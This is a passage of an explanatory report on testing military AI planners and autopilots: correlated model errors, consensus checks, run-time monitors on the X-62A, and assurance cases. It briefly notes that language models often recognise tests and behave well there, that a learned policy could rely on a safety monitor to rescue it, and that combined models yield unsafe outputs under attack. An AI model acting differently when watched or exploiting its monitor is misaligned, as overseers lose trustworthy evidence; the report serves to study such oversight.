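Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in almost every such case.

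Correlations between pairs of systems can also understate how often all the systems fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of open-ended maths problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 percent. The observed figure is uncertain because it represents just 17 problems.

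Buying from different model families doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used signals inside 15 models to classify claims as true or false. With one way of reading these signals, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another, that share rose slightly. The individual models' error rates also mattered, and a model that differed more from its partner could also be less accurate.

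All of this evidence concerns language models, but results from Go suggest that planners trained by self-play can share weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues found a ring attack that works against KataGo, and people have used the same kind of attack to beat two other programs that were built separately. A panel of all three could therefore have shared the weakness.

### What military systems are likely to share

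Separate contractors may still train their systems on the same exercise records. If the army has always practised against defenders who hold the ford, every system may learn to predict that defence. The systems may also receive the same intelligence in service, so one set of decoys could fool all of them.

A shared simulator is especially risky for planners that learn by exploration, because training rewards each of them for finding the same flaws. An army still has good reason to give every contractor the same simulator, since validating one is expensive and sharing it makes bids easier to compare. Contractors may also adapt the same base model, a large general-purpose model that developers train further for particular tasks. Two products that look different could then inherit the same mistakes.

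Testers can ask contractors to list these shared parts, but they should also measure how strongly the systems' errors are correlated. They can do this on small problems with exact solutions, where they know when each system is wrong. If two systems each err on 5 percent of 400 such problems, testers should expect about one joint error if the errors are independent and about seven if their correlation is 0.3. A count well above one is an early warning, although the correlation may be quite different on large, unfamiliar problems.

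Testers can also plant a fault, for example by putting the same bridge error into the training simulators of two planners, and see whether the cross-check flags the resulting plan. If both planners recommend sending the whole brigade across at once, the consensus gate will approve it.

### Good plans that only one system finds

Requiring consensus can also block good plans that are novel. Suppose two planners each have a 10 percent chance of finding a brilliant plan for the river crossing. If their chances are independent, at least one finds it 19 percent of the time, but both find it only 1 percent of the time. A rule that required both to propose the plan would therefore approve it in only about one in 19 of the cases where at least one planner found it.

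If their discoveries had a correlation of 0.3, the gate would approve it in 23 percent of those cases. Greater independence makes agreement better evidence but also makes agreement on an original idea rarer, so an army cannot get both safety and novelty just by making its systems more different.

Experiments with language models show how often majority voting can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), Ma and Zhang collected 16 answers from each of three models to each of 150 competition maths questions. When a model's most common answer was wrong, the right one was among its 16 answers in 43 percent of cases.

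When only one system finds a plan, Hill and Blair's proposed disagreement gate sends it to a person rather than discarding it. But they argue that people cannot understand the most creative plans in time, so the plans that most need cross-checking would go back to the human reviewers it was meant to relieve.

### Evaluating a plan instead of generating one

The other systems could evaluate the plan, which is often easier than generating it. A planner that would never have generated forty feints might still correctly predict that they would work.

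The fair test is to run the first planner's complete plan in the second planner's simulator, against enemies that the second team trained. The second planner's own rating of part of the plan can be misleading, because many learned planners estimate their chance of winning from a given position by assuming that they will make the remaining moves. If the first planner's plan depends on a feint at noon that the second planner would not make, the second planner may give the morning's movements a low rating.

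The evaluators can also share the generator's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models grade the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Similarly, a second planner might approve a plan because both planners overrate feints.

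Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Testers could ask two evaluators separately whether plan A is more likely to succeed than plan B, and whether B is more likely to succeed than A. If both evaluators answer yes to both questions, they have made the same error. In the researchers' tests, this kind of check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in models' direct answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot detect a shared error when both evaluators consistently prefer the worse plan.

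Ma and Zhang's results suggest that a check should calculate something new instead of repeating the same reasoning. When they asked a model to reason through a question again, it rarely overturned its original majority answer. They also had the model write eight programs to solve each question. When at least six programs agreed on an answer different from the majority answer, switching to it corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. The military equivalent is running the plan in a second simulator, which helps only if it does not share the first one's flaws. Even then, unlike a maths program, the second simulator depends on uncertain assumptions about the enemy.

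### Using disagreement to choose an experiment

Disagreement is most useful when it shows testers what to check. Hill and Blair compare their second gate to the way gunners expect the first shell to miss, observe where it lands and adjust their aim before firing in earnest. A brigade cannot use its first attack this way, but it can test one of the assumptions behind the plan.

Suppose one planning network predicts that a feint will draw half the defenders away from the bridge, and another predicts that they will stay. The staff can see that the predictions differ without understanding either network. They can look for records of how these defenders reacted to earlier feints, try the feint against a live opposing force in an exercise, or make a small movement near the river and watch the defenders with a drone. If the defenders stay, the first network's prediction is probably wrong.

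Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their software finds the steps at which several lines of reasoning diverge and has another model compare the evidence there. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, a situation in which voting always fails, the software chose the right answer 65 percent of the time on one set of maths problems and 82 percent on another. Military planning systems trained by self-play do not write out their reasoning, but testers can compare the systems' predicted battles hour by hour and find the first important difference.

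Such experiments take time, and a small movement near the river might reveal the brigade's intentions, so the army needs a rule for what to do until the disagreement is resolved. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed, because stopping a train is usually safe. Before the brigade moves, its commander can wait or use the doctrinal plan. Once half the brigade is across the river, stopping may be the most dangerous choice, so the staff should settle as many disagreements as they can before the first vehicle reaches the bridge.

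## Run-time limits and the move from simulation to live flight

The Swedish railway could turn its signals red because a stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Engineers who let a learned policy fly an aircraft therefore need a manoeuvre that leaves the aircraft safe and a rule for when to start it. Run-time assurance provides both. A simple, trusted monitor checks the complex system while it runs and overrides it when it is about to leave defined safe limits. The method is attractive when experts cannot judge the system's tactics, because the monitor does not need to evaluate them.

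### The monitor and the backup

Engineers often use a design called Simplex. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the system. It performs well but has no safety guarantee. A backup controller does something simple that engineers have verified, such as levelling the wings and climbing. A monitor switches between the two using a rule that engineers have to write for each system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for safely testing new controllers on equipment whose failure would be dangerous.

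*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. A program that can only fly straight and level could keep the aircraft in the air, even though it could not win a dogfight.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor predicts a critical angle one step ahead and takes over if the prediction passes a threshold. The threshold is lower than the angle at which the backup would reach its force limit.

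For example, suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at 150 metres per second. Its backup is a pull-up that reduces the rate of descent by 40 metres per second every second. Before it levels off, it loses this much height:

v² / (2a) = 150² / (2 × 40) ≈ 281 m

If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the pull-up, the aircraft falls another 75 metres. The monitor therefore has to act above about 356 metres. The general switching rule is to take over when:

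height ≤ v² / (2a) + v × delay + margin

The required height depends on the rate of descent. At 50 metres per second, the aircraft needs about 56 metres before any margin, so the learned policy can fly much lower if it descends gently. The margin covers errors in the other numbers. If damage weakens the pull-up to 30 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 450 metres. If the monitor waited until 356 metres, the aircraft would hit the ground while descending at 75 metres per second.

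F-16s already carry a system like this to protect human pilots. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler method, which they tested on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Their software, Guardrails, blends two commands instead of switching abruptly:

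command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,  λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin that would remain if the backup began now, and β sets how sharply control shifts. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, h is zero, λ is one, and the backup has full control. To find h, the software simulates the backup, a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest margin along the way.

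In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace. The tests did not include a learned policy, which might press against the limits in ways a pilot would not think of.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

Four years earlier, a learned policy had flown with far fewer restrictions in simulation. In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s at close range, using only guns. The winning program, from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

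The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation. It also supplied practice opponents, the best of which learned by self-play without human input (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), whose program came second, describe the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. A program could send 50 commands a second. Its aircraft did damage by keeping the opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and did more damage at shorter range. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight lasted at most 300 seconds.

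The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and swerved at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. At a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cross the gun's whole range in about 1.4 seconds. That is little time for a person to aim, but enough for a program to send about 70 commands.

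Air Force training rules forbid passes within 500 feet and restrict the angle of a gun attack. The programs had not learned to follow such rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the human pilot, Banger, began by obeying them, then tried to adapt to the program's methods. He survived longer in each round but never hit the program's aircraft.

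Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, stresses that nobody programmed the head-on attack. The learned policy departed from what a military teaches, though experts understood the attack immediately. They also knew that keeping a distance has a practical purpose, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage. In the simulation, the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never had to avoid debris.

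The program also had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat, according to Aviation Today (2020). The 5–0 result is strong evidence that the program flew and aimed better under those rules, but some of its advantage may have come from what the simulator left out. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, called the simulation a "limited environment".

### From the simulator to the X-62A

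AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme to build pilots' trust in AI for air combat. DARPA planned to move ACE from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size jets. It skipped the small aircraft because a full-size jet, the X-62A, was available, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

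Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, said that the earlier simulations had no rules about "how not to break the airplane", and that the team added them before live flight. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports his account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the magazine's 2020 article said that Heron's program stayed within the F-16's g limits.

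On the X-62A, the programs sent their commands from what a Lockheed Martin engineer called a "sandbox" within the flight controls. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips" that kept the jet inside its permitted flight envelope, helped it avoid collisions and restricted the use of weapons. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the AI independently.

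The first 12 flights took place between December 1 and 16, 2022, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Four developers, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron, supplied programs for DARPA's part of the tests. The programs used simulated weapons against simulated enemies. DARPA reported no major problems but noted "some differences" from the simulations, without specifying what they were.

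By September 2023, the X-62A had made 21 test flights for ACE. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes loaded them during flight.

This pace helped development but limits what the flights can prove. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Each new version also needs its own evidence. Run-time assurance makes rapid changes less dangerous because engineers can leave a tested monitor and backup unchanged while they rewrite the policy.

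In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks in mock combat with a crewed F-16. It flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally made nose-to-nose passes. Kohler reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a considerably higher speed, Mach 2. According to Defense News, two pilots in the X-62A switched between programs to compare them but never had to take over the flying.

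A speaker in a DARPA video said the AI broke no training rules during the campaign. The closest approach was 2,000 feet, four times the training minimum, so these flights did not repeat the 100-foot passes from the simulation. Officials would not say how often the AI won, and Hefron said that information was classified.

None of these accounts gives the number of times the automatic limits intervened. Testers would need that figure, because a policy that the monitor has to correct every few minutes is much less trustworthy than one that never reaches the limits, even if neither has an accident.

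### Flights from 2024 to 2026

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A on May 2, 2024 (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). His flight was a show of confidence and added little to the test evidence. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed what the aircraft's tests still lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat.

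The Air Force has since filled some of these gaps. Army Recognition reports that in February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that a program trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A. That April, in the HAVE HEAT project, a program used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept a T-38 jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Neither that article nor The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) mentions jamming or a target that tried to escape.

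Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put an outside developer's program on the aircraft and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous vehicles within "user-established operational limits". If users can set the limits, testers have to check the monitor across the whole range of permitted settings, including combinations that conflict. For instance, a high minimum altitude and a low maximum could leave too little room for the backup manoeuvre.

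The work has also moved beyond a single research aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. The next stage will test several programs in fights beyond visual range, where each aircraft has less information about the others. James Valpiani, the general then managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

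Demand for test flights is high. The Air Force wanted three research scenarios for the X-62A in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

### Why air combat suited this kind of testing

Run-time limits suit dogfighting unusually well because engineers can predict an aircraft's path over the next few seconds with equations checked against decades of flying. This lets them compute a safe region, the set of situations from which the backup can still recover. In the ground-collision example, this region contains every combination of height and descent rate for which the pull-up ends above the ground.

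A human opponent makes prediction harder but not impossible. Nobody knows which way the pilot of the other F-16 will turn, but the aircraft can only turn so hard, which limits where it can be a second later.

Close-range fights are also short. In AlphaDogfight they lasted at most five minutes, so testers could run many of them, and in the live flights testers could fit many test points into one sortie. If something goes wrong, a safety pilot can disconnect the program and fly home. The pilot is a second backup who can respond to problems the monitor wasn't programmed to detect.

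### Safe flying and good tactics

Staying within the run-time limits shows that an aircraft is flying safely, but testers need other evidence to decide whether it fights well. For example, a policy that flew an aircraft in gentle circles at 20,000 feet would never trigger the monitor, but any competent enemy would shoot the aircraft down.

Hefron told Defense News that the purpose of the 2023 dogfights was to show that the team could "safely test these AI agents". The flights are good evidence that it could, but public evidence about tactical skill comes mostly from simulation. Shield AI's co-founder told The War Zone that its fighter software wins 99.9 percent of engagements, but did not describe the opponents or conditions.

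To test tactics fairly, testers should leave the limits on and record each intervention alongside the result. Suppose a policy wins 80 of 100 fights, but the monitor kept the aircraft from hitting the ground in 30 of those wins. The backup flew part of those 30 fights, so the policy did not win them alone. The policy may have learned to dive at the ground and rely on the monitor to pull the aircraft out, if training never penalised it for this.

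### What formal verification adds

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design meets its specification in every case the specification covers, whereas a flight test checks one case. The Department of Defense lists methods such as model checking, which works through all the states of a finite model, and theorem proving. It warns that they can become too expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Run-time assurance lets engineers concentrate verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are much smaller than the learned policy.

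The proof of the ground-collision rule covers every rate of descent, including those that no test pilot has flown. The monitor acts while the aircraft is still higher than v × delay + v² / (2a), where v is the rate of descent and a is the minimum upward acceleration expected in the pull-up. The aircraft loses at most v × delay before the pull-up starts and v² / (2a) during it, so it levels off above the ground. The proof assumes flat ground, a correct altitude reading, a delay no longer than expected and an upward acceleration of at least a.

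In Singletary and colleagues' flights, one such assumption was slightly wrong. The guardrails never commanded more than the 4 g limit, which kept the actual force below 4 g in the researchers' simplified model of the aircraft. In the air, the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. The researchers say a wider margin or a more detailed model could remove the excess.

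Proving that the monitor works does not verify the policy itself. Valpiani said in The War Zone's 2024 article that there was no civil or military pathway to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems because they were difficult to understand and verify. With a verified monitor, engineers can fly such software in tests while that problem is unsolved.

### What the limits cost

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller's freedom depends on how much of the safe region engineers can certify. If the engineers in the ground-collision example assume the weaker pull-up as a precaution, the monitor takes over at 450 metres instead of 356. An undamaged aircraft then has 94 fewer metres of height in which to dodge a missile.

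Guardrails was similarly cautious. It began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Stronger intervention could have reduced the bouncing but would have left the pilot with less control. In combat, an enemy who knew where the floor was might chase an aircraft down to it and wait for a predictable pull-up.

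A limit that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground sacrifices almost no tactical value, but a training rule may forbid the tactic that makes a learned policy worth having. A ban on passes within 500 feet would have stopped Heron's program from flying its closest passes, though it could still have fired from farther away. The ban is plainly right in peacetime, but in war a commander might accept the risk of collision when a cheap uncrewed aircraft is attacking an expensive crewed one.

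Testers can estimate how much a run-time limit reduces performance by running the same simulated fights with and without it. They should retrain the policy with the limit in place, because a policy trained to finish a pass at 100 feet may be badly placed when the monitor breaks it off at 500. The official who sets the limit would then at least know its effect in that simulator, such as a fall in the win rate from 90 to 70 percent.

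### From an aircraft to a campaign

Some of this also applies to the brigade at the river. A program that checks a plan's fuel, timing and protected sites beforehand can repeat those checks as reports come in and enforce airspace limits the same way. For example, if a column is 60 kilometres from its fuel depot, the program can require it to turn back or refuel before its remaining range falls to 60 kilometres plus a margin. A late or false report could still make these checks wrong.

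A program cannot compute a safe region when safety depends on the enemy's response, because engineers would need to know what will happen after the backup begins. The ground does not react when an aircraft pulls up, but defenders who see a brigade withdrawing may chase it, shell the bridge or stay where they are. The aircraft in the example levels off less than four seconds after its pull-up starts, whereas a brigade may need hours to get back across a river, and the enemy can act throughout.

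Escalation is even harder to limit. Suppose the planner recommends destroying a radar near the border of a neutral country. That country might protest, or it might enter the war. A commander can forbid strikes within 20 kilometres of the border, and a program can enforce that exactly, but nobody can prove that a strike at 21 kilometres is safe. A series of permitted actions can also provoke a reaction that no single one would have. Forty small movements, each within the rules, might together look like preparations for an invasion.

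A commander can switch off the planner at any time, but this does not bring back the units that have already moved. The staff can reduce this risk by requiring the plan to include points at which the brigade can still stop, and by preparing a conventional fallback for each of those points. People would have to estimate whether each fallback would work, because this could not be calculated.

Such a requirement would also exclude some good plans. Grant's march on Vicksburg would probably have failed it, because he had given up the supply lines that a conventional withdrawal would have needed.

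## Building the argument that a system is fit to field

Simulators, red teams and run-time monitors each produce a separate result, and none of these alone is enough for a general to decide whether to field a system. An assurance case combines the results in a structured set of claims about the system, with evidence for each claim and an argument that links the two. A claim might be that planning software never sends a truck beyond its fuel range. The evidence might be that a program checked 3,000 of the software's plans and found no breach. The argument would then need to give reasons for thinking that 3,000 plans made in a laboratory are a good guide to the plans the software will make in a war.

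Richard and colleagues think the argument linking the data to the claims is the weak part for new AI systems. An organisation can state clear claims, collect plenty of data and meet every procedural requirement without anyone examining whether the data support the claims.

### How sound evidence can fail to support a claim

Porter and colleagues give the example of a machine that travels ahead of advancing troops and reports whether the route contains mines. Testers try it on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones. It raises the alarm on 99 of the mined routes and correctly passes 95 of the clear ones, so it is right 97 percent of the time. But the troops need to know how likely it is that an alarm means a mine, which depends on the share of routes that contain mines, m:

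P(mine, given an alarm) = 0.99 × m / ( 0.99 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m) )

An alarm is right 69 percent of the time if one route in ten contains mines, but only 17 percent of the time if one in a hundred does. The test results are accurate, but they apply to a place where half of all routes contain mines.

According to Richard and colleagues, test evidence supports a claim about war only as far as the tested system, the conditions, the sampled situations and the measures match reality. The situations sampled in the mine detector's tests did not. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. For example, a supply planner could shorten the average delivery time while the one artillery battery about to fight runs out of shells. Test conditions are a particular problem with language models. Recent ones often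 identify a situation as a possible test, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues published their review of language-model agents used in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test, and supplemented the reading with about a dozen interviews.

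They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them. For example, suppose an agent proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A common test design would put both changes in the class "reassign a unit" and test only one.

The review left out planners with a fixed learned policy, so the last column of this table is a judgement about which assumptions also fail for them.

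| Assumption | Why it weakens for an agent | Does it hold for a fixed learned policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | The agent builds new actions from its tools | No. Situations that look alike to people can lead to very different plans |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult | Mostly. The policy reads a fixed set of inputs, though an enemy can falsify them |
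| Connections to other systems stay fixed | The agent can gain tools and data feeds in service | Yes, until engineers connect something new |
| Repeated trials are independent runs of one stable process | Small variations build up from step to step | Yes, in a simulator |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any update | Partly. The policy stays the same but the enemy does not |
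| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold | Yes, though the reward may never have matched the commander's aim |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other free text, which nobody can specify in advance | No, if several planners change one another's situations |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent is opaque and leaves little time to step in | No, if the plans are ones that experts cannot judge |

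About half the assumptions hold reasonably well for a fixed policy, so it is easier to test than an agent. But this does not help testers deal with an enemy who adapts or a staff that cannot follow the plan.

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature. Three are about specifying the system: the army trusts it only for a defined role and context, testers can recognise an unsafe plan from the steps behind it even when the final answer looks fine, and software checks high-consequence actions against exact rules before they happen.

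Another three are about changes that occur while the system is in service: that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation, that they can trace it to its cause, and that they can get a correction to every part of the system in time for it to help.

The last four claims are that testers can measure and explain how a team of agents differs from its members, observe the messages that pass between them, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team. These claims matter because a team can be unsafe even when each member is safe alone. In an experiment that the review cites, two models each complied with an attacker less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time.

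None of the ten claims covers human supervision. Richard and colleagues acknowledge other limits in the review. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents, without running tests, and many of the proposed remedies have not been validated in command and control. The review is a useful guide to missing arguments, but it does not measure how often agents fail in service.

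### A worked case for a supply planner

Imagine an AI planner that schedules supply convoys for a brigade. Four times a day it recommends which trucks should go where, by which roads and when, and a transport officer accepts, changes or rejects the plan. It learned by playing millions of simulated campaigns against a program that chose where to ambush the convoys. Its plans sometimes send fuel on long detours or use empty trucks as decoys, which no manual recommends. Its policy has not changed since training.

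The developer claims that "its plans are better than a staff's". Testers cannot support this, because it does not specify which staff, which enemy, or what counts as better. They could support something like this:

"For a brigade with 60 to 120 supply trucks, on farmland with paved roads, and for plans of up to 48 hours, at least 99.9 percent of the planner's schedules stay within the limits on fuel, loads and drivers' hours. In two simulators, its on-time rate is at least 3 percentage points higher than that of the schedule in the manual."

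Suppose the testers run each kind of schedule through 2,000 random missions in each simulator. In one simulator, the planner's convoys arrive on time in 81 percent of missions and the manual's in 72 percent. In the other, the figures are 78 and 72 percent. The smaller lead is 6 points, and its margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96 × √( 0.78 × 0.22 / 2000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 2000 ) ≈ 0.027

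The true lead in that simulator could therefore be as small as 3.3 points, which is why the claim promises only 3. Each part of the claim has its own evidence and its own weakness:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 120 trucks | Missions with fleet sizes drawn from the whole range | Losses could take the fleet below 60 halfway through a plan | Brigade commander |
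| Farmland with paved roads | Missions on ten real maps, and live convoys timed on two of them | Shelling can turn a paved road into a cratered one | Brigade commander |
| Plans of up to 48 hours | Full-length missions, including some in which officers changed the plan midway | An enemy may learn the convoys' habits over several plans | Division commander |
| Fuel, loads and drivers' hours | A separate program checked 3,000 plans and found no breach | The fuel figures may be wrong for old or overloaded trucks | Army's head of transport |
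| A lead of 3 points in two simulators | 2,000 missions for each schedule in each simulator | Both simulators may share a faulty model of ambushes | General who approves fielding |

The last column matters because testing will not remove every doubt. Richard and colleagues recommend that any remaining uncertainty have an owner and an expiry condition. The Department of Defense similarly advises writing down before deployment how much risk is tolerable and what range of behaviour is acceptable. A brigade commander can accept the risk of a shrinking fleet because the commander will see it shrink and can go back to the manual. But the commander cannot judge whether two simulators share an ambush model, so someone who can order another test should own that risk.

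The department also warns that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to calculate. If each of the five parts is 95 percent likely to be true and the doubts are independent, the whole claim is 77 percent likely to be true (0.95⁵). Without assuming independence, the figure could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. A general who sees five solid-looking parts may not realise that the chance of at least one being false could be as high as one in four.

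The narrow claim is also easier to support partly because it is only about simulators, while the general wants to know how the planner would do in a war. Applying the result to a war requires a further claim, that the simulators represent ambushes well enough for a lead in both to mean a lead on real roads. Exercises with a live opposing force would give some support, but probably not enough to establish a lead as small as 3 points. The general could still reasonably approve the planner if the likely harm from being wrong is small, for example if its convoys would then do about as well as the manual's. A 3-point lead in simulation is a poor reason to approve it if a wrong schedule could leave the brigade without ammunition.

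### How evidence expires

An update invalidates only some of the evidence about a system. If engineers retrain the planner to use a new type of truck, the program that checks fuel, loads and hours can still reject bad schedules once they have added the new truck's figures, because it is separate from the planner. But the planner's lead over the manual was measured with the old policy, so testers have to measure it again. Richard and colleagues suggest written rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change. They also suggest change plans that authorise a limited range of modifications in advance, an idea taken from medical device regulation.

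A system's memory can make test evidence out of date even without a software update. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own earlier inferences together with observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. The software version has not changed since the test, so nothing prompts a retest.

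A fixed policy avoids this, but the data it reads can still accumulate. If the supply planner reads a table of ambush risks that grows after every attack, then after a month of heavy fighting the table could mark nearly every road as dangerous. The planner would then receive inputs that its testers never tried.

Porter and colleagues advise against letting a system keep learning during operations, because each change could make it worse and would need testing. They also doubt that the system would learn much. OpenAI's game-playing programs needed 10,000 years of play to reach a skill that takes a person roughly 10,000 hours, and a brigade runs too few convoys to provide that much experience. Porter and colleagues recommend that the system record new situations so that engineers can use them for periodic retraining and test the result before it reaches the troops.

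New enemy tactics are harder to schedule around. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit the system and how quickly its owners can respond. If the army starts work on a remedy only when the enemy first uses a new tactic, then:

share of time exposed = army's response time / ( enemy's search time + army's response time )

Suppose the enemy takes three weeks to work out how to predict the planner's detours, and the army then takes ten weeks to retrain, retest and distribute a new version. The planner will be exposed for ten weeks out of every 13, or 77 percent of the time. Cutting the response to two weeks reduces this to 40 percent. If testing takes up most of the ten weeks, the army has to choose between a well-tested planner that the enemy can predict and a less well-tested one that the enemy can't.

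Evidence can also stop applying when users find new uses for a system. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. A transport officer might likewise use the supply planner to evacuate civilians, although its limits cover drivers' hours and loads but not passengers.

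### Shadow use and staged fielding

Porter and colleagues compare a difficult system to a medical resident. A hospital starts a resident on low-risk tasks under close supervision instead of certifying them for brain surgery after one examination. Senior doctors ask what the resident would do in harder cases, and as the resident's record grows, the hospital reduces supervision and assigns riskier tasks. An air force could certify an uncrewed combat aircraft in the same way. It would first certify the aircraft only for reconnaissance, while the aircraft recorded what it would have done with its electronic weapons. If the records looked good, the aircraft could use those weapons with a person approving each attack.

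The army might begin with shadow use of the supply planner. The staff plans the convoys as usual, and the planner produces its own schedule from the same information without anyone acting on it. The staff should not see the planner's schedules at first, because they might copy them and spoil the comparison. At four plans a day, 75 days would produce 300 schedules. If none breached a limit and the plans were independent, the army could be 95 percent confident that the breach rate was below 1 percent. The army would also learn how often real missions fall outside the approved range of trucks and roads, which it can't learn from the simulators.

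Like replaying past cases, shadow use gives much weaker evidence about whether the schedules would have worked, because the enemy sets its ambushes for the staff's convoys. Each new schedule also starts from the situation left by the staff's last plan, so shadow use never tests how the planner handles the results of its own decisions.

The system could next schedule real convoys far behind the front, with an officer approving each schedule, and then convoys within reach of enemy artillery. The Department of Defense calls its version of this approach task-based certification and compares it to the way people earn qualifications one at a time. The approach lets troops use part of a system early and limits the damage from a mistake.

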